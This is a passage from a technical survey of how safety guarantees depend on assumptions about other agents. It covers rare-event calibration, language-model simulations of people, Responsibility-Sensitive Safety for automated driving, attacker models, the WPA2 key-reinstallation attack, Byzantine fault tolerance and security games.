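Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know r without some prior knowledge of the change. They estimate it from data gathered under the new conditions or, if there are none, from the most similar conditions on record. Using similar conditions is reasonable for traffic somewhat denser than before, but much less so for a street full of people leaving a concert. Their theorem also assumes that the planner finds an acceptable plan at every step, so the guarantee does not cover a robot that freezes in a crowd. It also does not cover changes that people make in response to the robot, which Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

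### Rare behaviour

A planner allows for behaviour to which its model assigns a high probability, so most of the remaining danger comes from behaviour the model rates as unlikely. The training data also contains the fewest examples of that behaviour.

For a failure rate of one in a million, the quantile rule requires at least 999,999 calibration encounters, because k cannot exceed N. With exactly that many, k equals N, and the circle has to reach as far as the largest error in the set, so its size depends on a single encounter.

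Even a million encounters are not really enough, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With N encounters, the chance that the true failure rate of this particular circle is above one in a million is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ, which is about 37 per cent for a million encounters and 5 per cent for roughly three million. The same calculation applies to any claim that a behaviour is rare because nobody has seen it. If the behaviour happens with probability p, the chance of n encounters without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. If the behaviour turns up once, the number of encounters needed to support a rate below one in a million rises to about 4.7 million.

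One car that passes 100 pedestrians a day would need 82 years to collect three million encounters. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would need a month, so collecting enough data is sometimes practical. Claims about particular kinds of people are harder to support. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is a child chasing a ball, the same fleet would need about 800 years to collect enough data for a one-in-a-million claim about such children.

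The fleet also cannot ensure that people keep behaving the same way, and a small change in behaviour matters more when the claimed failure rate is lower. If one pedestrian in a thousand starts to behave in a completely new way, the failure rate can rise by up to a tenth of a percentage point. That would barely change a failure rate of 10 per cent, but it could raise a rate of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

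Noisy-rational models can produce tiny probabilities from little data, but only by extrapolating. In the shop-door example, the probability of a step into the road is 1 in 36,000 with β = 10 and about 1 in 300,000 with β = 12. The two values predict almost identical walks, and designers would have to watch at least tens of thousands of steps to tell them apart. Until then, the figure mostly reflects their choice of formula. This is another reason to keep the worst-case stopping check behind a probabilistic planner.

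### Language models as simulated people

Designers who cannot observe millions of encounters might try to simulate them with large language models, which can respond to a situation as a described person would. These models can also be used in fields such as finance and customer service, where physical limits such as a top speed don't constrain what people do. Researchers tested such simulations extensively in 2025 and 2026.

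Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate the responses. The predicted effects were systematically too large, but they correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, even for experiments published after the model's training data ended.

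In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they simulated 12 classic studies of judgement, bargaining and social psychology. They ran ten models, mostly small or low-cost, with 6,588 simulated participants in each configuration. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. When the direction was right, 54 per cent of the effects were less than half or more than twice the human size. In one study, people preferred a sure option when the wording stressed gains and a gamble when it stressed losses, but the simulated participants often took the sure option with either wording.

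The two projects used different tasks and models, so the gap between their results is not surprising. Both found that models predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. This is a serious weakness in a safety case, because the proof uses the size of a probability.

Predicting individuals is harder still. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a digital twin of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes on both the people and their twins. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale.

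| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Little of the 0.748 accuracy depends on knowing anything about the person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) used a stricter baseline, which predicted each answer as the average of other participants' answers. This baseline beat the language model in all four datasets. Where participants had answered the same questions twice, 61 per cent of the variation around the average was stable, but the model accounted for only about 5 per cent.

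The more worrying finding for safety is that simulated people are too alike. The twins' answers varied less than real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated respondents chose extreme answers less often than people did. In the survey panels of *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), almost no simulated respondents chose options that a moderate share of people choose. Designers who used such a population to work out what people might do would miss real behaviour, beginning with the most unusual.

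Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, can restore the variety. Ahn and colleagues report that it raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. However, the fine-tuned model captured less than half as much of the differences between individuals on particular questions as it had before.

Simulated people can also make a system look safer than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people bring 165 airline and shopping problems to an AI customer-service agent, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, so designers who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would have underestimated the failure rate by about two-fifths. Real customers were terse and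 often left out details, while simulated ones volunteered everything at once and were more agreeable. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's.

Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic, though newer models may do better. When they told one model how real users behave, its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) shows that predictions based on text descriptions of experiments can fail badly under unfamiliar conditions, and even reverse a real relationship, without standard validation detecting it.

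Conformal prediction can be applied to a language model, as to any other predictor, and would show how large the model's errors are. But the calibration errors have to be measured on real people, so simulated people cannot supply the missing three million encounters.

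## Reasonable-behaviour assumptions in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Drivers mostly assume that other people will drive properly, rather than planning for everything other cars could physically do or working out probabilities. A *reasonable-behaviour assumption* builds this habit into a world model by limiting other agents' actions to what can fairly be expected of them, even if they could do worse. The fullest example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

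### Why "never crash" became "never cause a crash"

A car on a busy motorway can have other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, it cannot avoid a crash. Cars are surrounded like this on every motorway with more than two lanes, so the only policy that always avoids the situation is to stay parked. A proof that a car will never be in a crash must therefore assume limits on what other drivers do.

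Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replaced the goal of never being in a crash with that of never causing one. The idea comes from the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS uses formulas to fix one interpretation of reasonable care, which courts decide case by case. The interpretation should agree with human judgement, let a car drive normally without blocking traffic, and allow engineers to prove that the car follows it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not think testing could replace such a proof. They estimated that supporting a claim of one fatal error per billion hours would take 30 billion miles of driving, and argued that a simulator validated with one driving policy might be inaccurate for another.

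RSS formalizes five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, and never take it by force.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another.

Under RSS, the guarantee's specification S permits crashes that other people cause, and its set B contains only behaviour within the limits that RSS places on those people.

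### The safe following distance

The first rule is the easiest to make precise. Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and neither ever reverses. The leader may suddenly brake at up to b_max. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, and might be accelerating at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. If the follower's speed is v_r and the leader's is v_f, the smallest safe distance is

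$$d_{\min}=\left[\,v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ .$$

The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the follower accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during a delay of 0.5 seconds before braking. It can cover 15.4 metres in that time and reach 31.5 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², it then needs another 124 metres to stop, for a total of 139.4 metres. The safe distance is this total minus the leader's braking distance.

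| Assumed limit on the leader's braking | Leader's braking distance | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56.25 m | 83.2 m | 2.8 s |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 94.4 m | 3.1 s |
| No limit | 0 m | 139.4 m | 4.6 s |

If the designers assume the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², its stopping distance is 11.25 metres shorter than the model's minimum. A follower that kept exactly 83.2 metres away and braked at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 34 km/h. The theorem would still be true, because the leader's behaviour was outside B.

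The follower could have avoided this crash by braking at 4.4 m/s², which most cars can easily do on a dry road. If the leader can brake at up to 10 m/s², raising b_min from 4 to 8 m/s² cuts the safe distance from 94.4 to 32.4 metres, but the car must then brake hard whenever it gets too close.

### The proof for one lane

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the distance between the cars is less than the safe distance. The follower must then make the *proper response*. For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. While stopped in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving.

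In the worst case for a single episode of braking, the follower accelerates throughout the delay and then brakes as gently as the rule permits, while the leader brakes at its limit from the start. Since b_max is greater than b_min, once the leader is slower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the beginning or at the end. The formula makes the starting distance just large enough for the follower to stop behind the leader.

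An induction then extends this result to a journey of any length:

1. The follower starts from a standstill, and only when the distance is safe.
2. While the distance remains safe, there is no crash, because the situation would have to become dangerous first.
3. When the situation does become dangerous, the follower begins its proper response. At that moment the gap equals the safe distance, so the calculation for a single episode shows that the cars do not collide.
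4. The episode ends when the distance is safe again or the follower has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits until the distance is safe. In both cases the argument returns to step 2.

A car can respond to each nearby car separately and obey the strictest limit, as it can with several pedestrians, but only because the rules never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule telling a car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. The first car might also have to brake for the one in front, so engineers would have to analyse all the vehicles together.

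### What computer-checked proofs found

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff rebuilt the argument in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They found "substantial shortcomings" in the original, although its conclusion was correct. On their reading, the original argument ruled out a collision during a time interval because the leading car was ahead at the beginning and at the end, but the two cars' position curves can cross and cross back in between.

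They fixed this by proving a stronger claim than the absence of a crash, namely that the point where the follower would stop if it braked at b_min is always behind the point where the leader would stop if it braked at b_max. The proof took about 700 lines. Adding more cars in the same lane took about 100 more, but extending the proof to sideways movement, which Crisafulli and colleagues say the original paper had treated as straightforward, needed 64 separate cases. They also proved that a car can use its actual acceleration in the formula instead of the maximum. In the example above, a follower holding a steady 30 m/s would then need 71.3 metres instead of 83.2.

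Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the single-lane result with a different program, KeYmaera X, and nearly the same condition on stopping points. They also describe monitors that detect when the cars' observed motion no longer fits the model. A monitor can detect that the car in front is braking harder than the model assumes only once it happens, as with a pedestrian leaving the pavement.

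Proofs about more complex manoeuvres can require stricter assumptions. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, modelled a car that must change lanes between other vehicles and stop at a chosen place on the hard shoulder. They wanted to prove both that the car would get there and that it would not crash, and they assumed that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends RSS proofs to junctions, warns that an overly strong assumption "may be false and thus threaten the value of a safety proof".

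### Brakes, tyres and ice

The proof requires the leader's braking limit to be higher than the follower's guaranteed braking. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this condition crucial. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, showed that the safe-distance formula can fail without it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, but the leader can brake at only 4 m/s² and the follower brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the follower would stop well short of the leader's stopping point. However, the follower briefly travels faster than the leader before its better brakes take effect, and closes the gap by 2.4 metres. If the cars started closer together than that, they would collide while braking. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected equation for such cases.

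Mistakes in the formula are easier to fix than uncertainty about the numbers in it. Most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but Koopman and colleagues doubt that this limit holds for every vehicle on public roads. Better tyres or brakes can raise it. Worn brakes, a puddle or a downhill slope can also make the follower brake less effectively than expected. The two cars may have different grip on the same stretch of road, if the leader's tyres are on a cleared track and the follower's are on ice beside it.

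Assuming the worst value for every parameter can make the guarantee vacuous. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of more than half a kilometre when the follower is on ice and the leader has good grip. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety separately for each. The car then estimates which category it is in. If a ball rolled into the street, for example, the car would switch to a category in which a child may follow, and would slow down. The proof within each category involves no probabilities, but the complete guarantee depends on the probability that the car has chosen the right category. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded this work and employed one of its three authors.

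The response time can vary too. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider cars that send some of their planning to a remote computer over a wireless network. In the example with two cars at 30 m/s, lengthening the delay from 0.5 to 1 second raises the safe distance from 83.2 to 111.4 metres. Dehler and colleagues add a "guarded" state, in which the distance is too short for remote planning but long enough for the car to switch back to its own computer.

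### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of b_max as a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness. A high limit makes it less likely that a real leader will exceed it, but forces the car to keep further back. With no limit at all, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. (In the strict sense used earlier, a model is either sound or not. They treat soundness as a matter of degree.)

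They argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. This is reasonable because a manufacturer that chose its own limits could shorten its cars' following distances by assuming that everyone else brakes gently, and most of the added risk would fall on people who had no say in the choice. Regulators also have to consider the leader, which under RSS must not brake harder than b_max while the car behind is too close. If the limit is 8 m/s², a driver who then brakes at 10 m/s² to save a child breaks the rule. Koopman and colleagues point out that capping a car's braking too strictly would cause other kinds of crash.

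Regulators had set few such values by January 2022, when an overview by the engineers' association IEEE (2022) listed only two precedents. German rules let an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE 2846-2022 sets out a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving (IEEE, 2022). For each of several common scenarios, it identifies the quantities that need a limit. When one car follows another, the quantity is the lead car's braking. When a car drives beside another road user, the quantities include that road user's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. The overview gives these limits as symbols, without values, and says that the standard doesn't define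 pass or fail criteria.

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024) offers guidance on choosing the values, updating them as a scene develops and checking the choice. The 2025 amendment to the main standard, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios such as merging lanes and lane changes, and more types of road user, but does not prescribe how a car should behave in those scenarios. According to the scope statements IEEE issued while drafting both documents, compliance does not guarantee that the overall system is safe. A developer can consider every assumption on the list and still choose a bad value or build a car whose sensors miss a pedestrian.

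The IEEE standard also uses a different idea of what is reasonable. It defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition depends on how often people do something, whereas the duty of care concerns what they ought to do. For example, under RSS, an approaching car may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. Some pedestrians do cross against the signal, so the IEEE scenarios include them.

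The studies listed in the overview give maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for walking pedestrians and 4.0 m/s for joggers, and one gives up to 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers. A limit of 2 m/s, as in the earlier pedestrian example, would cover only the walkers.

### If everyone complied

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they call "utopia", that no collisions occur if every road user always makes the proper response. They extend the single-lane argument to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and places where road users cannot see one another. With several lanes, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When a car cuts in, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so that car must stop moving sideways.

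The theorem shows that the rules are consistent, since they never cause a crash when everyone follows them. It gives no estimate of how many crashes would happen when some people break them.

Recordings of real traffic suggest that many drivers don't keep a safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in its German data failed to do so about 8 per cent of the time, assuming a reaction time of one second. In both German and Chinese data, roughly one lane change in four left an unsafe gap to the car behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from recordings published by the self-driving company Waymo. Just over half of the drivers kept strictly to its safe-distance rule, and the rest broke it, mostly by a little.

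These percentages depend heavily on the definition of a safe distance. The German figure, for example, was much higher than an earlier estimate that left out reaction time. The percentages also describe the gaps that drivers leave, whereas an automated car's proof that it won't hit the car ahead depends on how hard that car brakes. If the car ahead is tailgating another, that does not undermine the proof.

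Tailgating matters more when the automated car cannot see past the vehicle in front, because RSS then allows it to assume that this vehicle is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Without this assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue, a car would always have to be ready for a stationary obstacle hidden by the vehicle in front. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 metres back, which is further than many drivers stay on a motorway. If the German figure is typical, the assumption of a safe distance is false about one time in twelve. A crash also requires an obstacle and a late swerve, so the risk is far smaller than that, but the proof does not quantify it.

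Unsafe lane changes affect the automated car more directly. The single-lane proof assumes the car is at a safe distance when danger begins, and that assumption fails when another driver cuts in too closely.

### Freedom from blame is not safety

A car that follows RSS can still kill someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a pedestrian standing at a crossing with a red light. The car may approach at normal speed and must stop if the pedestrian steps out while it still can, but it is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out too late for it to stop. On a quiet residential street the pedestrian has priority, but the model still assumes some self-preservation. A person standing in the road may start to accelerate at 2 m/s², but is assumed to react after half a second and stop after covering 50 centimetres in total, so the model does not cover a child who keeps running after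 a ball.

RSS is attractive partly for legal reasons. Hasuo explains that manufacturers face unpredictable liability for crashes, and that RSS gives them a clear boundary because a vehicle that follows its principles is not responsible for an accident. Hasuo also says that RSS cannot be expected to eliminate accidents, because other drivers may break the rules. A manufacturer may care a great deal whether its car caused a crash or merely failed to prevent it, but the people involved may be injured equally badly either way.

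The fifth rule is the main reply to this objection. If another driver fails to make the proper response, the automated car must brake or swerve to escape if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. Suppose a car cuts in 40 metres ahead at 30 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². Under the basic rules, the duty falls on the car that cut in, and the car behind does not have to brake. If the car behind braked at the usual 4 m/s², it would crash at about 67 km/h. It can stop in time by braking at 6.2 m/s², and the fifth rule requires it to do so. The rule also covers the earlier case in which the leading car braked at 10 m/s² when the model allowed 8 m/s².

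This answers much of the objection, but it does not restore the original guarantee. The rule only helps if an escape exists, and the car in the middle of the motorway may not have one. It also relies on what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a naive prediction, in which the other car keeps its current acceleration until it stops. A plan that works if the other driver continues to brake at 2 m/s² may fail if they then brake at 8 m/s². Unlike the basic proof, which covers everything the leader might do within its limits, the fifth rule covers only one prediction about a driver who has already broken them. It should prevent many crashes in practice, but there is no proof of how many.

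### Disputes over responsibility

If two road users can see each other and collide, at least one of them failed to make the proper response, and RSS holds whoever failed responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign when one road user is hidden from another. Suppose an automated car follows another car at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The automated car has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. The automated car was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance, and the stationary vehicle did nothing. The driver in front broke the rules but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such an accident may have no clear responsible party.

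Changing the limits can also change who is to blame. If a lead car brakes at 9 m/s² and the car behind hits it, the lead car broke the rules under a limit of 8 m/s² but not under a limit of 10 m/s². Some causes are nobody's fault. Hasuo excludes a lead car that stops dead because a comet hits it, and Koopman and colleagues mention a boulder falling onto the road.

In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) object that RSS assigns responsibility to whoever departed from the proper response, without explicitly considering what caused the outcome. Courts usually consider causation too. Their alternative metric measures how much an agent's action reduces another agent's collision-free options, compared with what the first agent would normally have done. For example, a robot scores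 0.6 if it cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves the pedestrian 40 such options, when going straight on would have left 100. A score of 1 means that the robot left the pedestrian no way to avoid a collision.

Unlike RSS, this score also measures how much an action restricts other people when no crash follows. But it depends on what counts as the first agent's normal action, so it still requires a standard of expected behaviour. George and colleagues suggest that RSS could supply one for road traffic.

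## Adversaries who look for what the model leaves out

Drivers who break a traffic rule are rarely trying to cause a crash. Attackers look for the situation in which a system fails, so its average failure rate is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. Suppose three guards share eight gates, never two at the same one. An intruder who picks a gate at random meets a guard 37.5 per cent of the time, however the guards divide their hours. But if the back gate is guarded only 5 per cent of the time, an intruder who has watched the guards will go there and get past 95 per cent of the time.

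Let f(b) be the probability that a system fails when someone takes action b. If careless people take action b with probability p(b), the failure rate is the average Σ p(b) f(b). Against an attacker who can choose b freely, the failure rate is the largest value of f(b), however rarely anyone else would take that action.

Attackers can also search for rare failures. If a program fails on one input in a million, an attacker who can test 1,000 random inputs a second on a copy of it will find one that fails in about 17 minutes on average.

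### An attacker who controls the network

Designers of security protocols usually assume a very powerful attacker. Dolev and Yao, in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, pointed out that encryption which defeats eavesdroppers may still fail against an "active saboteur", who impersonates users or alters messages. The standard attacker model in formal proofs carries their names. As *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes it, every message passes through the attacker, who can read, alter or redirect it. However, the attacker cannot break the encryption. These abilities amount to a few rules:

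- The attacker learns every message that anyone sends.
- With an encrypted message and the right key, the attacker learns the contents.
- The attacker can build new messages from any keys and messages already learned.
- The attacker can send any of these to anyone, and can hold back anyone else's messages.

This is a worst-case model, and the rules allow infinitely many attacks. A typical proof shows that no sequence of these steps ever gives the attacker a secret key. It does not cover flaws in the encryption, users who give away their passwords, or chips whose power consumption reveals the key.

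Researchers can sometimes prove some of the model's assumptions. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) presents an idealized encryption library for use in proofs and a real implementation that is provably secure under active attack.

### How a proved Wi-Fi protocol failed

WPA2 is a widely used protocol for encrypting Wi-Fi traffic. A device and an access point first exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key, then encrypt their data with it. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof for the handshake, and other researchers proved the encryption secure. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that for more than a decade nobody found an attack on the handshake apart from password guessing, until Vanhoef and Frank Piessens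 found one.

WPA2 encrypts each packet with a key and a packet number, and the same number must never be used twice with the same key. When a device receives the third handshake message, it installs the key, starts numbering packets from zero, and confirms with the fourth message. If the confirmation is lost, the access point resends the third message, and the device reinstalls the key and restarts the numbering from zero. New packets then reuse earlier numbers, which can let an eavesdropper decrypt them. Bad reception can cause this, and an attacker can cause it deliberately by blocking the fourth message.

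The two proofs were still correct:

1. The handshake proof showed that the attacker does not learn the key.
2. The encryption proof showed that the data is safe if the attacker does not know the key and no packet number repeats.

Nobody had proved that packet numbers never repeat. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) attributes the failure to researchers studying the two parts separately. Studying them together is hard because the number of cases grows exponentially as a protocol gains parts.

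The 2005 proof missed the attack because its model of the honest devices was too narrow. Its attacker model was adequate, since an attacker who controls the network can block a message. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identifies three simplifications in the proof, any one of which was enough to hide the attack. The proof treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of steps, with no way back to an earlier one. It did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption. It tracked only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter always increased.

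The first repairs failed too. Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their suggested fix would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken* (2018), Vanhoef and Piessens got around the defences, partly by using the messages that let a device sleep to save power. They concluded that preventing these attacks was harder than expected and that a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard would help.

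Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. They included repeated messages, key renewals and sleep mode, and made the worst-case assumption that any repeated packet number gives the attacker the key. Without repairs, the model reproduced the attacks. After adding two repairs, they proved that the keys stay secret and that each side can be sure whom it is talking to. The first repair stops a device from resetting the packet numbers for a key already in use, and the second makes it delete the key for group messages before it sleeps. The proof has about 70 intermediate steps, and Tamarin checks nearly all of them automatically in around two hours.

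In the new proof, Cremers and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker might make a device reinstall a group key and accept old group messages again. The model also leaves out programming mistakes, such as one that made some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected.

### How many participants may be hostile

Some systems have to work even when some of their members are hostile. For example, servers that keep copies of a bank account might need to agree on whether a payment went through. Computer scientists call a server *Byzantine* if it may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different servers. The attacker here is weaker than Dolev and Yao's, because messages between honest servers still get through.

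Suppose there are n servers, of which up to f are Byzantine. A server cannot wait for more than n − f answers, because the other f may never reply. Two honest servers may therefore act on answers from different groups of n − f. Any two such groups have at least n − 2f members in common. At least one of these must be honest, or the Byzantine servers could give the two groups contradictory answers. This requires

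$$n-2f>f,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>3f.$$

Fewer than a third of the servers may be Byzantine. With three servers, A and C might each act on their own answer and B's, and B could tell A that the payment went through and C that it did not. With four servers, each acts on three answers, so any two of these groups of three share at least two servers, and only one of those can be lying. The limit is higher if the servers sign their messages and every message arrives within a known time.

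Mathematics cannot prove that fewer than a third of the servers are hostile, because that depends on who runs them. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over each of four servers. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets two or more servers, which is more than a third, about once in 1,700 attempts. If all four run the same software and one flaw opens them all, the attacker gets all four once in 100 attempts. Attackers have good reason to look for such a shared flaw, and one company may also secretly run several servers under different names.

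The limit is also a problem when most members are selfish rather than hostile. Suppose ten people store backups of one another's files. One is hostile, seven will cheat to save disk space if they can get away with it, and two always follow the rules. If the selfish members count as Byzantine, eight out of ten are faulty and no guarantee is possible. The *BAR model* therefore divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic members follow the protocol even when it is against their interests, while rational ones follow it only when it serves their interests. The designers first prove that rational members have nothing to gain by cheating, so the seven will behave like the two altruistic ones. Only the hostile member then counts towards the limit. However, the proof now depends on knowing what the rational members want. A member who would benefit if the service failed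 has to count as Byzantine.

### Guards, gates and human attackers

Researchers have directly compared worst-case and behavioural models of attackers in *security games*. In these games, a defender with too few guards to protect every target chooses how often to guard each one. The attacker sees these frequencies, but not the guards' current positions, and picks one target.

Take one guard and two gates. An attack on gate 1 while it is unguarded gains the attacker 4 points and costs the defender 2. At gate 2, it gains the attacker 2 and costs the defender 10. If the guard is there, nobody gains or loses anything. The best way to divide the guard's time depends on the model of the attacker:

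| Model of the attacker | Time at gate 1 | Average loss if gate 1 is attacked | Average loss if gate 2 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| MATCH | 33% | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Quantal response | 24% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Worst case (maximin) | 17% | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The first plan makes both gates worth 1.33 points to the attacker, and assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing gate 1. If the attacker chooses gate 2, the attacker still gets 1.33 points, but the defender loses ten times as much. The worst-case plan minimises the larger of the defender's two possible losses.

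*Quantal response* is the noisy-rational formula under another name, with each choice scored by the attacker's expected points. The table uses 0.76 for the formula's parameter, an early estimate from experiments. MATCH is a compromise between the rational and worst-case plans, and doesn't predict which mistakes people make. In its usual setting, the defender's result falls short of the plan by no more than attackers lose by choosing a worse target. In the example, an attacker who switches to gate 2 gives up 2 points, and the defender loses 2 more.

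*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) tested MATCH against quantal response with 363 online workers, who played 8,823 games. Each game had eight gates and three guards. The workers saw the rewards, penalties and guarding frequencies for every gate, and earned more money if they chose well. Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH gave the defender a significantly better result in 42 and quantal response did in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. Quantal response's forecasts failed a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100 sets.

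Pita and colleagues then refitted the formula's parameter separately for 15 sets of payoffs. MATCH still won 8 and lost none. They had picked all 15 from the sets that MATCH had already won, so this is weak evidence about the other 85.

A better behavioural model reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that people do not multiply rewards by probabilities. They replaced the attacker's expected points with a weighted sum, called *subjective utility*:

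$$-9.85\,x+0.37\,R+0.15\,P,$$

where x is the probability that a guard is at the gate, R is the attacker's reward for success and P is the penalty for failure, a negative number. With these weights, guarding a gate 10 percentage points more often deters people about as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people playing ten games. The predictions passed the test of fit in 51 per cent of the 100 earlier sets, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

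They then compared the new model with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs. The table counts statistically significant wins for the defender, and its first row gives the earlier result from Pita and colleagues.

| Test | Behavioural model won | No clear difference | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantal response, online workers | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Subjective utility, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
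| Subjective utility, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, 24 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They chose more rationally than the online workers, and the behavioural model's lead over MATCH was smaller, perhaps because its weights came from the workers. But the experts were still far from perfectly rational. The plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse than the behavioural model's plan in all 22 sets, and the difference was significant in 19 of them.

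Much of the behavioural model's lead also disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same subjective utility and tuned its setting. The behavioural model then won 5 sets to MATCH's 3. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what attackers care about, which a robust method can also use.

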